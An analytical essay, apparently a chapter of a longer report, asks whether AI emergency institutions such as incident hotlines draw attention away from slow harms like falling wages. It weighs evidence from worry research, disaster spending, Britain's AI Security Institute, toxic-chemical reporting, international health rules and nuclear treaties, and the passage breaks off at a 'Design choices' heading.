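The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of four short news items, mixed in with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose. The first item would have nothing to do with AI. The second would be the real announcement of the US–China incident channel. The third would be the same announcement with an added sentence saying that the channel does not deal with lost wages or the concentration of power. The fourth would describe an AI incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, without mentioning an institution, to show how much a reminder of danger raises concern by itself. Participants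 would then say whether they think anyone is dealing with AI's effect on wages, how much that effect worries them, and whether they support specific measures, such as a law requiring companies to report job losses caused by AI. They would answer similar questions about sudden AI accidents, to show whether reassurance spreads from one problem to the other. Each person would answer only once, and could give part of their payment to a group that campaigns on AI and jobs, which would test effort as well as opinion.

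Kim and colleagues' figures imply that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 21 points out of 100. With that spread, researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group, or nearly 7,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. If the second group supported wage protection as much as the first, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 2 points, that would be strong evidence against the critics' claim about the public. If support fell in the second group but not in the third, the hotline could stay but the press release would need rewriting.

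Testing the effect on officials would require a separate study, because a representative sample of the public contains almost none. With 300 legislators and senior staff in each of two groups, researchers could detect a difference of about 5 points. They would miss a small effect, but they would detect one at least half as large as the smallest drop in support for regulation that a weak industry-wide pledge caused among the activists Malhotra and colleagues studied.

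## Whether attention to emergencies crowds out slow harms

Even if news of a hotline leaves people's views on regulation unchanged, slow harms could still lose attention. A person's attention is what she notices and worries about, while an institution's is the agenda time, staff and money it gives a subject, and one can change without the other. An official may worry a great deal about falling wages and still spend the whole week on cyberattacks because that is the office's job.

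People could also lose interest in slow harms without feeling reassured. A new AI crisis institution might make them so afraid of accidents that they have no worry left for wages. Critics can't easily combine this with the claim that the same institution calms people. If worry is limited and the institution makes someone less afraid of accidents, she should have more worry left for wages.

### The finite pool of worry

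The psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea of a "finite pool of worry" in the 1990s to explain why public concern about the environment rises and falls. She proposed that people can only worry so much, so concern about one threat falls as concern about another rises. Supporters of the hypothesis point to the 2008 recession, when economic fears seemed to make some people more doubtful that climate change was real or serious.

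Two ideas rival the view that attention to emergencies crowds out slow harms. Affect generalisation means that worry spreads, so someone frightened by one danger becomes more alert to others. Rational prioritisation means that people deliberately put a long-term problem aside while a sudden one threatens them. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* sets out all three ideas in relation to air pollution, which does its damage gradually, like the slow harms of AI. Rational prioritisation is the least worrying for critics of emergency institutions, because people who set a problem aside on purpose can return to it when the emergency ends.

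The Covid-19 pandemic was an unusually severe test of the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the respondent's own family, the average rating fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. On most questions about whether climate change was real and caused by people, respondents became slightly more convinced. Climate change was named as the bigger threat to the world's future by 55% of respondents and Covid-19 by 33%, though respondents were almost evenly split on the threat to Britain.

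During the early months of the pandemic, people wrote about climate change much less often, though they thought it no less serious. In the year before the pandemic, 0.145% of tweets tagged with a British location contained the word "climate". Between March and August 2020 the share was 0.064%, a fall of more than half.

The survey has weaknesses. A third of the people who answered the first questionnaire did not answer the second. Australian wildfires and large climate protests between the two could have raised concern enough to hide a fall caused by the pandemic. The questions were also mostly about beliefs, while the hypothesis is about the feeling of worry. By contrast, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed.

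Still, if a lockdown barely changed British beliefs about climate change, news of an AI hotline is unlikely to push other concerns out of many people's minds. But climate change was already familiar, which weakens the comparison. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a permanent part of people's pool of worry in the decade since the recession. Few people have worried about AI's effect on wages for that long, so that concern may be easier to displace, as climate concern seems to have been in 2008.

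### Headlines about AI catastrophe

Many critics of AI safety work have claimed that talk of human extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

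Participants read five headlines with short opening texts on one of three topics: AI catastrophe, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in one style, so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

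The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted P-value corrects for this, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
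| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing immediate harm too, which fits affect generalisation better than a finite pool of worry. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in the second study, which narrowly missed the cutoff for statistical significance. The fall was nearly 5 points on a 100-point scale, which would matter if it were real.

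The third study did not reproduce the fall. Its P-value before adjustment (0.45) implies that the true effect there probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. The difference may come from chance or from the design, because participants in the second study rated one statement of each kind while those in the third rated them all. The impact question is also an odd measure of distraction, because after reading about human extinction, a person may rate biased hiring software as less significant by comparison while caring about it as much as before. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than their title makes.

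The results apply only partly to AI emergency institutions. No participant read about a hotline or a crisis body, so the experiments show how people respond when they hear about a danger but not that a government is dealing with it. Immediate harms also overlap only partly with slow ones. Job losses are both, but the gradual loss of human influence over the state is not already in the news.

A questionnaire that asks people to rate job losses also makes them think about job losses. It can show whether they still consider the harm serious, but not whether they would have thought of it that week without being asked. The same distinction separates British beliefs from British tweets in 2020, and the steady beliefs about nuclear war that Fiske reported from the collapse Boyer reported in the share of people who called it the most urgent problem. An open question, such as what worries people most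 about AI, would come closer to measuring attention.

### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues examined the same complaint as philosophers, by writing it out as premises. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
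- Political leaders concentrate on laws about possible future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from today's harms. The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the concern. Technology executives are prominent, but executives in other industries have dominated policy debates too, usually by playing risks down. A company that talked up the risk of extinction to avoid regulation would be gambling, because frightened politicians might regulate it more.

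On the second premise, they argue that even all four effects together would not necessarily distract anyone, because attention to one subject does not always reduce attention to another. They cite a 2023 analysis that found that interest in AI ethics, measured by online searches and funding for AI ethics organisations, had held steady or grown as talk of extinction increased. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator might have to choose between requiring developers to remove biased material from their training data and adopting a measure aimed at existential risk.

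This is a good reply to the claim that attention to catastrophe necessarily comes at the expense of everything else, but a weaker one to the claim that slow harms would otherwise have received more attention. Funding for AI ethics could have grown, but by less than it would have otherwise. Some of the evidence is also out of date. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk while signing others on deepfakes. California has since enacted SB 53, which concentrates on catastrophes, although this doesn't show that the law led the state to do less about other harms.

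In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues for attending to short-term and long-term risks together. He admits that time and money are finite but thinks this favors a joint approach, because separate groups of specialists are inefficient. His main principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Defenders of AI hotlines can use this principle, but so can their critics, because the gradual disempowerment of humanity would be as bad as many of the sudden disasters that hotlines are for.

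A public debate can cover both emergencies and slow harms more easily than an institution can. Both subjects can gain readers at the same time, but an analyst who spends a day on a cyberattack can't also spend it on wages. Institutions can hire more analysts, but whether they do depends on what politicians gain from it.

### Why governments pay for relief

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied what American politicians gain from spending on disaster relief and on preparedness. Relief pays people after a disaster, such as farmers who lost crops. Preparedness includes flood defences, training for firefighters and planning for hurricanes. They combined federal spending in more than 3,000 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, so that permanent differences between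 counties could not explain the results, and allowed for national swings.

The president's party won more votes in counties that received more disaster relief. Preparedness spending made no difference to the vote on average. But Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, including more than $7 within one four-year election cycle. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

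They suggest several reasons voters might behave this way. Relief goes to individuals, while a flood wall is shared. People notice a cheque after a hurricane, and television covers it, but hardly anyone sees a drainage scheme working. The benefit may arrive after the president who funded it has left office. Nobody can observe how bad the flood would have been without the wall. Voters may also care more about the present.

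All these reasons apply at least as strongly to slow harms from AI. A law that stopped wages from falling over fifteen years would produce no event for television to cover, and the politician who signed it would probably have retired before anyone could measure the effect. A government that acts to win votes would therefore neglect the problem whether or not it had an AI hotline.

But hotlines and crisis plans are also preparedness, since governments set them up before an emergency. Healy and Malhotra count grants for earthquake planning as preparedness. If their finding carries over to AI, politicians will gain little from running a crisis body well in quiet years and much more from spending heavily after an accident. They would then neglect an emergency institution for the same reason as a programme on wages, and the institution's main advantage would be that a president could announce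 it at a summit.

The same data contain a case that looks like crowding out. Spending on preparedness for natural disasters, excluding a grant programme for fire services, fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute this to a shift in priorities towards terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Most of the fire service grants were for terrorism, and with those included, preparedness spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55. A larger total therefore doesn't guarantee more for every danger, so concern about AI accidents may not raise spending on all AI risks. This is only one episode, though, and natural disasters are themselves emergencies rather than slow harms.

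Voters may be less short-sighted than election results make them look. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities put prevention first even among Republicans and people with little trust in government. Respondents who heard arguments for both still preferred prevention, by almost as much as those who heard arguments for prevention only.

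Gilens and colleagues argue that voters fail to reward prevention because they rarely hear about it. They cite a study of state legislators who wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention, and so would have had little reason to publicise prevention. The policymakers in the climate disaster game by Andrews and colleagues made a similar mistake when they expected citizens to relax. The surveys used online volunteers and first explained what prevention meant, so they may overstate how much people normally think about it. They also dealt with sudden disasters. But they are a reason to doubt that the public would object to more government spending on slow harms. Officials may be neglecting those harms because they misjudge what voters want.

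### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the best-known case of an AI body narrowing its attention. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name and remit at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025.

Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in *Letter AI Security Institute*, addressed to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said his department was dealing with those through other programmes, including one that funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. He said the change matched what the public expected of such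 a body, but gave no polling to support this.

The institute kept a broad technical job. Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models from any source, including open models, which anyone can download. It would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the national cyber security agency, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He also wrote that the government could not ignore possible risks from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. So the institute still studied loss of control, which many researchers consider the most serious AI risk.

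People disagreed about how much had changed. According to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change", while Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among the critics. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying its focus had been on security "from the start". If Hogarth was right, the announcement mostly gave up work the institute had never prioritized. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from its 2023 mandate.

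The announcement gives some support to the idea that a focus on emergencies caused the narrowing, because the government chose the gravest dangers and moved a continuing social harm out of the institute. But other explanations fit at least as well. Kyle presented the change as a way to help the country "unleash AI and grow the economy". Fortune compared his remarks to the message of the US vice-president, JD Vance, who had just criticised excessive caution about AI in Paris. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, emphasised the turn towards defence and national security in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. A government could want economic growth, good relations with Washington and closer ties between AI companies and its armed forces without thinking about emergencies.

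The institute's choice of which subjects to keep also doesn't follow the line between sudden and slow harms. Fraud and child sexual abuse are continuing harms made up of many separate crimes, and the institute took on more work on them. Like biological weapons, they involve a criminal or an enemy. Work on bias, which can occur without anyone intending harm, went elsewhere. Kyle's letter does not mention wages, and falling wages don't involve a criminal or an enemy either, so a security body would probably leave them out even if it had time to study them.

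The case shows that an AI body's purpose can determine which harms its staff study, and that a minister can change that purpose with a speech. It doesn't show that work on slow harms fell across the government. To find out, researchers would need to know how many people and how much money the department devoted to bias, jobs and similar subjects before and after February 2025.

### Sahoo's model of policy myopia

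Sahoo imagines governments around 2049 that rely on AI systems more capable than people. "Policy myopia" is the tendency to deal with visible crises before less visible structural risks. Sahoo thinks it could become the main way people lose influence over government, through three mechanisms that reinforce each other, whereas most writers treat it as a mistake that better management could correct.

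In salience capture, AI systems that choose what people see would favour whatever holds attention, so officials would come under pressure to deal with the latest outrage even when they knew another problem was more important. In the capacity cascade, each crisis takes analysts and money from prevention, the best forecasters leave because of constant interruptions, and eventually nobody in government knows how to do the work. In value lock-in, AI systems would go on applying the values people first gave them after public morality had changed and officials had lost the skill to object.

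Sahoo describes another effect that resembles false reassurance, called "legitimacy laundering". Suppose a government opens a register where citizens can challenge decisions made by AI. People see that officials have recorded their objections but don't notice that almost none succeed. The register makes the system look accountable, which lets the government hand even more decisions to AI. The example is hypothetical, but researchers could test it by comparing how many people trust real complaints procedures with how many complaints succeed.

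The central equation describes how a government's capacity to question AI decisions, *C*, changes from one year to the next:

next year's *C* = this year's *C* × (1 − *δD* − *α*)

*D* is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI, *δ* is the rate at which delegation erodes skill, and *α* is the extra loss in years when officials don't use their skills. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. If officials delegated half their decisions and didn't use their skills, capacity would shrink by 13% a year and halve in about five years.

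In the simulation, governments reach a point of no return after about 18 years. Giving people formal ways to challenge AI decisions delays it to about 25 years, and separate funding for prevention delays it to about 38. Only the full set of reforms leads to recovery. The point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years if the rates of loss are slower, and after 8 to 12 years if they are faster.

These dates should carry almost no weight. Sahoo took the two rates from studies of other things, including outsourced manufacturing and privatised prisons, and did not fit them to data on any government's use of AI. Some of the conversions are also doubtful. One group of studies found that people lose 5% to 15% of a professional skill each month without practice. Even 5% a month compounds to 46% a year, yet Sahoo uses such figures to support a rate of 8% to 12% a year.

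More fundamentally, the equation has no term for anything that could increase capacity, such as hiring or training. Capacity can only stay level or fall, and if officials keep delegating, it will fall towards zero for any positive *δ* and *α*. The equation guarantees that every scenario ends in the same place, so this agreement is not the sign of robustness that Sahoo takes it to be. The equation alone can't produce the recovery under the full set of reforms, so that recovery must depend on some further assumption.

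Sahoo also tries to validate the capacity cascade with US budget figures, which show prevention spending falling from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation. The paper describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. That can't be right, because $150 billion is less than 6% of the roughly $2.7 trillion the federal government spent in 2007. The percentages make sense only as shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. The totals also depend heavily on how prevention is defined, since Healy and Malhotra's narrower category averaged only $195 million a year. Even if the figures were accurate, a fall after the 2008 financial crisis would not show that the crisis caused it, and Sahoo acknowledges that one country over one period is too little evidence.

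The paper is best read as a clear hypothesis. It does not cover hotlines, and salience capture would affect even a government without emergency institutions. But the capacity cascade plausibly explains how a crisis body could harm work on slow problems without misleading anybody. For example, a ministry might have 40 analysts studying AI's long-term effects. If each serious incident pulls away ten of them and three of the ten never return, 25 analysts are left after five incidents, even though no minister decided to cut the programme.

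### Budgets that crises cannot consume

Sahoo's main remedy for this is a protected budget for prevention. The constitution would guarantee the budget, only a supermajority of legislators could change it, and officials could not spend it on a crisis. Sahoo accepts that this is wasteful, because prevention staff would keep to their own work while colleagues were short of help. Sahoo also proposes that people should always deliberate over the most important decisions, that separate regional forums should keep debating public values, and that laws should limit the use of economic power to gain political power.

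Healy and Malhotra's figures support protected budgets even without the simulation. They show a government cutting one kind of preparedness when another danger became more prominent, and a protected budget would have prevented the cut. It would also have cost little, since preparedness spending was about 6% of relief spending.

There are also good arguments against them. In a real catastrophe, keeping 40 capable analysts away from the response could lead to more deaths. A constitutional guarantee is very hard to change, so it could preserve a list of priorities long after people had learned that other problems mattered more, a form of the value lock-in that Sahoo warns about. Money alone does not stop a minister from asking the best people to help for a few weeks, which can turn into a year.

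An ordinary law could avoid most of these difficulties. A legislature that created an AI crisis body could fund a separate team for slow harms, let the crisis body borrow that team's staff for no more than 60 days, and review the team's priorities every five years. It could also require the ministry to publish how many working days its staff had moved from slow harms to emergencies. After a few incidents, those records would show whether emergencies take people away from slower problems, which nobody has yet measured for AI.

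## How emergency institutions can raise awareness

An AI hotline might worry people instead of calming them, because they may take it as a sign of danger. This is the awareness effect. An institution's ordinary work could also raise concern over time, in four ways:

- Its reports produce data that did not exist before.
- It gives a kind of incident a name that enters public debate.
- Governments widen its scope after starting narrow.
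- Its staff learn how serious the problem is and press for more action.

Nobody has tested these mechanisms on an AI institution, but chemical safety, public health and nuclear power all have records long enough to compare.

### Counting toxic chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next summer a leak at one of the company's plants in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which made towns plan for chemical accidents and companies report them immediately. The law also required factories to report how much of each listed chemical they released in an ordinary year. The government publishes these figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

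This emergency law nearly excluded slow harms. The House of Representatives voted 212 to 211 to extend its reporting rules to chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects and other long-term damage.

The first figures, released in 1989, showed that factories had put about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in a year. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) estimated that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of the release. In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate 189 toxic air pollutants, after two decades in which the agency had set standards for only seven. The inventory was one reason, because it let supporters of the new law say how large the problem was, but Congress had also argued about air pollution throughout the 1980s.

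It is harder to tell whether the inventory made factories cleaner. Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 46% between 1988 and 1999. But stricter air pollution laws took effect in the same years, and factories could stop reporting a chemical by keeping their use of it just below the threshold. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this kind of non-reporting could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, the real fall could be as small as about 28%. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found that readings from government air monitors did not always show the large drops that companies reported.

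So the inventory clearly raised awareness of a slow harm, and probably changed some companies' behaviour. It could do this because it covered routine pollution as well as accidents, and because it named each factory, which let neighbours and investors put pressure on the owner. Under California's AI law, by contrast, developers report only critical safety incidents. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymous yearly summary that combines the incidents, and the law exempts the original reports from public records requests. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but it also prevents investors from marking down a company over what it reported.

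### From three diseases to any hazard

Emergency rules with a narrow scope can become narrower even as new dangers appear. The 1969 International Health Regulations initially covered six diseases, according to the World Health Organization. Amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 1981, doctors described the first cases of what became known as AIDS, which the regulations did not require states to report.

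The organisation's governing assembly asked for a revision in 1995, after cholera had returned to South America, plague had broken out in India, and Ebola had broken out in Zaire. Drafting was slow until 2003, when SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, spread to more than two dozen countries. The version that governments adopted in 2005 covers events of any origin, including chemical and radioactive ones. A state must notify the organisation within 24 hours if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

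Data from the old reports did little to bring this about, because governments often concealed outbreaks for fear of losing trade and tourists. Emergencies outside the list and the actions of the organisation's staff mattered more. During the SARS outbreak, staff acted on unofficial reports and advised travellers to avoid affected places, although the regulations did not clearly authorise them to do so until the 2005 text. This supports the claims that staff push for more and that governments widen narrow rules, though the change took 36 years and several frightening epidemics.

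The revision also created a named category, the "public health emergency of international concern". The organisation declared one for Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until March. Governments began to act much faster after its director-general used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, though the word had no legal force under the regulations. Cases were also rising steeply by then, so the word may have made little difference. Still, an independent panel that reviewed the response called February a lost month. An official category does not attract attention by itself, and the term in California's AI law, "critical safety incident", is not much more vivid.

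Names may matter more for counting harms than for headlines. Gomez and colleagues argue that a trigger for reporting depends on agreed definitions, which in turn depend on data that somebody holds. If nobody has defined a harm, nobody can score it, so it can't trigger a report. In their example, two AI companies have measured overlapping problems under different names. OpenAI counts users who show signs of a mental health crisis, while Anthropic counts conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could distort a person's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Nobody can add the two figures together or say which company has the bigger problem. An AI office that required both companies to use one definition would produce new, comparable figures, even if the public never learned the term.

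### From nuclear emergencies to nuclear safety

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government did not admit it until monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. By September, governments had negotiated two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires states to notify other countries of accidents that could affect them, and the other sets terms for emergency help. The treaties are the closest nuclear equivalents of an AI notification protocol and an AI crisis response body.

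Eight years later, governments agreed a treaty on preventing accidents, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). It requires states to license and inspect nuclear power plants, assess their safety throughout their lives, and plan to shut down any plant they can't bring up to standard. Two IAEA staff members, Jankowitsch and Flakus, contrast the convention's "preventive and continuous" approach with the 1986 treaties, which apply only after an accident, in *International convention on nuclear safety*.

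The convention's preamble names the two emergency treaties, but that doesn't show that they helped bring it about. A speech by the agency's head, Hans Blix, at a conference in Vienna in September 1991 is better evidence. According to IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Matters Relating to Nuclear Safety* (1991), Blix recalled that voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance had become binding treaties "with unprecedented speed" after Chernobyl. Later in the speech he suggested that fundamental safety principles might become binding too, and that this could strengthen national regulators. The head of the organisation responsible for the emergency treaties was arguing for prevention. The conference asked for a proposal, and negotiators finished the text in under three years.

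But Chernobyl itself could explain both steps. European Community governments proposed the 1991 conference in February 1990. Brinkhorst, a senior Community official, credited the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl with creating momentum for an international safety regime. The convention's duties came largely from safety principles the agency's experts had written, not from anything states had learned by notifying each other of accidents. Governments were also worried about old reactors, and one of the conference's five topics was plants built to earlier standards.

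The emergency treaties probably made the safety convention easier to propose, because they had shown that states would accept binding rules on nuclear accidents, but they were probably not necessary for it. The sequence is weaker evidence that the treaties led to the convention than it is against the critics, who would expect governments to relax once they had a notification system. The agency also expanded its safety programme in 1986, and governments were asking for more within four years, which counts against blaming complacency for the eight-year gap between the treaties and the convention.

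The prevention treaty was weaker than its list of duties suggests. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, points out that it has no provisions for verification. States report to each other at least every three years and discuss the reports. The negotiators intended the treaty to work by encouragement.

They also left out radioactive waste, a slow harm that can last for thousands of years, but they published a commitment to negotiate a separate agreement on it as soon as possible. Governments adopted that agreement in 1997. The series of treaties that began with emergency telephone calls eventually covered a slow harm, as the negotiators had planned.

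### Japan's emergency zones

Japan had joined these treaties, but its officials disagreed about whether better emergency planning would frighten people. Its guidelines limited detailed planning to people living within 8 to 10 kilometres of a nuclear power station. That distance was based on the assumption that the containment vessel, the strong shell around a reactor, would not fail.

IAEA guidance recommended an inner zone, up to 5 kilometres from a large reactor, where people would leave as soon as operators saw signs of damage to the core, without waiting for a leak. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which oversaw the regulators, began to consider such a zone in March 2006. The government's investigation committee reported, in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, that the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA),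 strongly objected. NISA said that a large release of radiation was extremely unlikely, that local people would have to consider moving homes and facilities, and that the change would make existing plans look inadequate.

One of the commissioners, Shizuyo Kusumi, recalled a lunch that May at which NISA's head, Kenkichi Hirose, told them, "Don't wake a sleeping child." He reportedly said the public had finally been reassured after a fatal accident at a uranium plant in 1999, and asked why they should stir up anxiety again. Emails that the commission released in 2012 support this account. The Japan Times' *NISA iced safer nuke evacuation zones* (2012) quotes NISA's warning that wider zones "could cause social unrest and increase popular anxiety".

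NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from the parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 disaster, instead attributes the fear of worrying residents to the Nuclear Safety Commission itself. According to the report, the Safety Commission also feared that new precautions would strengthen opposition to a plan to burn plutonium fuel. The government committee found that the Safety Commission did not consider NISA's argument about public fear rational. The Safety Commission had a practical reason for waiting, because the zone would work only if plant operators had agreed levels of emergency at which people should leave. Both inquiries found that someone in authority worried about the public's reaction and that Japan did not adopt the zone.

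When the earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, the government ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave, then extended the order to 10 and then 20 kilometres, all in about a day. Only a fifth of residents of the plant's host town knew about the accident when the first order came. About 146,500 people had to leave, and 60 hospital and nursing home patients died that month from complications of the evacuation. A 5-kilometre zone would not have prevented most of this, but it would have required planning for an accident in which containment might fail. Japan now plans for zones of about 5 and 30 kilometres, according to its Cabinet Office.

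The dispute is often awkward for both sides of the argument about AI. Officials expected people to read a new precaution as a sign of danger, which is the awareness effect. But Hirose also thought that existing emergency measures had reassured the public, which is what critics of emergency institutions fear. Both could be true if a measure alarms people when it is new and comforts them once it is familiar. An AI hotline might then raise concern in its first months and lower it later.

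However, this is only evidence of what officials believed. Nobody tested whether wider zones would have frightened residents, and policymakers have been wrong about such reactions before, as in the climate disaster game. The more certain lesson is that a government may keep its emergency plans too small if it expects them to alarm the public.

### What AI disclosures led to in 2026

Developers and outside researchers published several detailed accounts of harm from AI in 2025 and 2026. The clearest policy response followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Within about five weeks of publishing its technical report in August, OpenAI had called for binding national rules, the United States and China had announced their incident channel, and six developers had signed the White House Accord. The timing does not prove that the report caused any of these steps. The accord's promises are about preventing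 failures, so policy moved beyond emergency response, as it did in the nuclear case, but none of the promises concerns wages or the concentration of power.

The response to sexualised images made with Grok came closer to addressing a cumulative harm, and neither the evidence nor the power to act depended on an AI emergency institution. Gomez and colleagues take their estimate of the number of images from AI Forensics, a European non-profit. In January 2026, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images were appearing. It could do so because Parliament had already passed an online safety law.

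California's law on companion chatbots also addressed a harm that no emergency rule had covered. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The governor signed it in October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI published its estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. Parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths had campaigned for the law, so individual tragedies helped prompt it before that estimate was available.

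Anthropic's figures on disempowerment have had less visible effect. The company analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than one in 1,000, though Gomez and colleagues note that the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The figures come from sampling ordinary use, much as the Toxics Release Inventory counts ordinary pollution.

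These cases offer little evidence so far that emergency institutions raise awareness. Disclosures did sometimes lead to policy on cumulative harm, but they came from companies, researchers and bereaved parents. The institutions were also very new. California's first annual summary of incidents could provide such evidence, but only if it includes something that outsiders did not already know.

### Does awareness reach slow harms?

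Critics can accept that emergency institutions raise awareness of emergencies and still object that this does nothing for slow harms. The history of the International Health Regulations supports this objection. The regulations have expanded from three diseases to almost any sudden hazard, but governments dealt with tobacco through a separate treaty in 2003 and with the gradual spread of drug-resistant infections mainly through a separate plan in 2015.

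Another reason for doubt is NAIIC's finding that Japan had revised its nuclear laws only as stopgaps after particular accidents, so predictable risks went unaddressed. After the 1999 accident, for example, the authorities set up emergency medical facilities for radiation without considering exposure over a wide area, and most of the facilities were too close to the Fukushima plant to use.

Awareness can even fail to spread within one regulator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators required nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. Nils Diaz, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said in 2011 that similar measures would have mitigated the Fukushima accident. NISA knew about the requirements but, according to the government committee, treated them as a confidential security matter and had too few people working on them. The chairman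 of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission thought NISA should have shared the information with its safety staff.

The chemical and nuclear waste cases went better because the same material causes both sudden and slow harm. A tank of solvent can explode or leak slowly, and the same factory holds the records of both. This suggests that an AI emergency institution is most likely to help with slow harms that show up in the same records as emergencies. A developer's logs can show a stolen model, a manipulated user and a gradual rise in users who rely on a chatbot for their decisions, so staff who examine the logs for one could notice the others. But employers, tax authorities and statistical offices hold the evidence of falling wages, and an incident team has no reason to ask them for it.

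So the objection is strong for wages and the concentration of power, and weaker for manipulation, dependence on chatbots and a gradual loss of human oversight inside AI companies. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are consistent with this, since reading about catastrophe made people slightly more likely to think AI capable of immediate harm. But a legislator can't learn what to do about wages from a general impression that AI is dangerous.

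### Design choices

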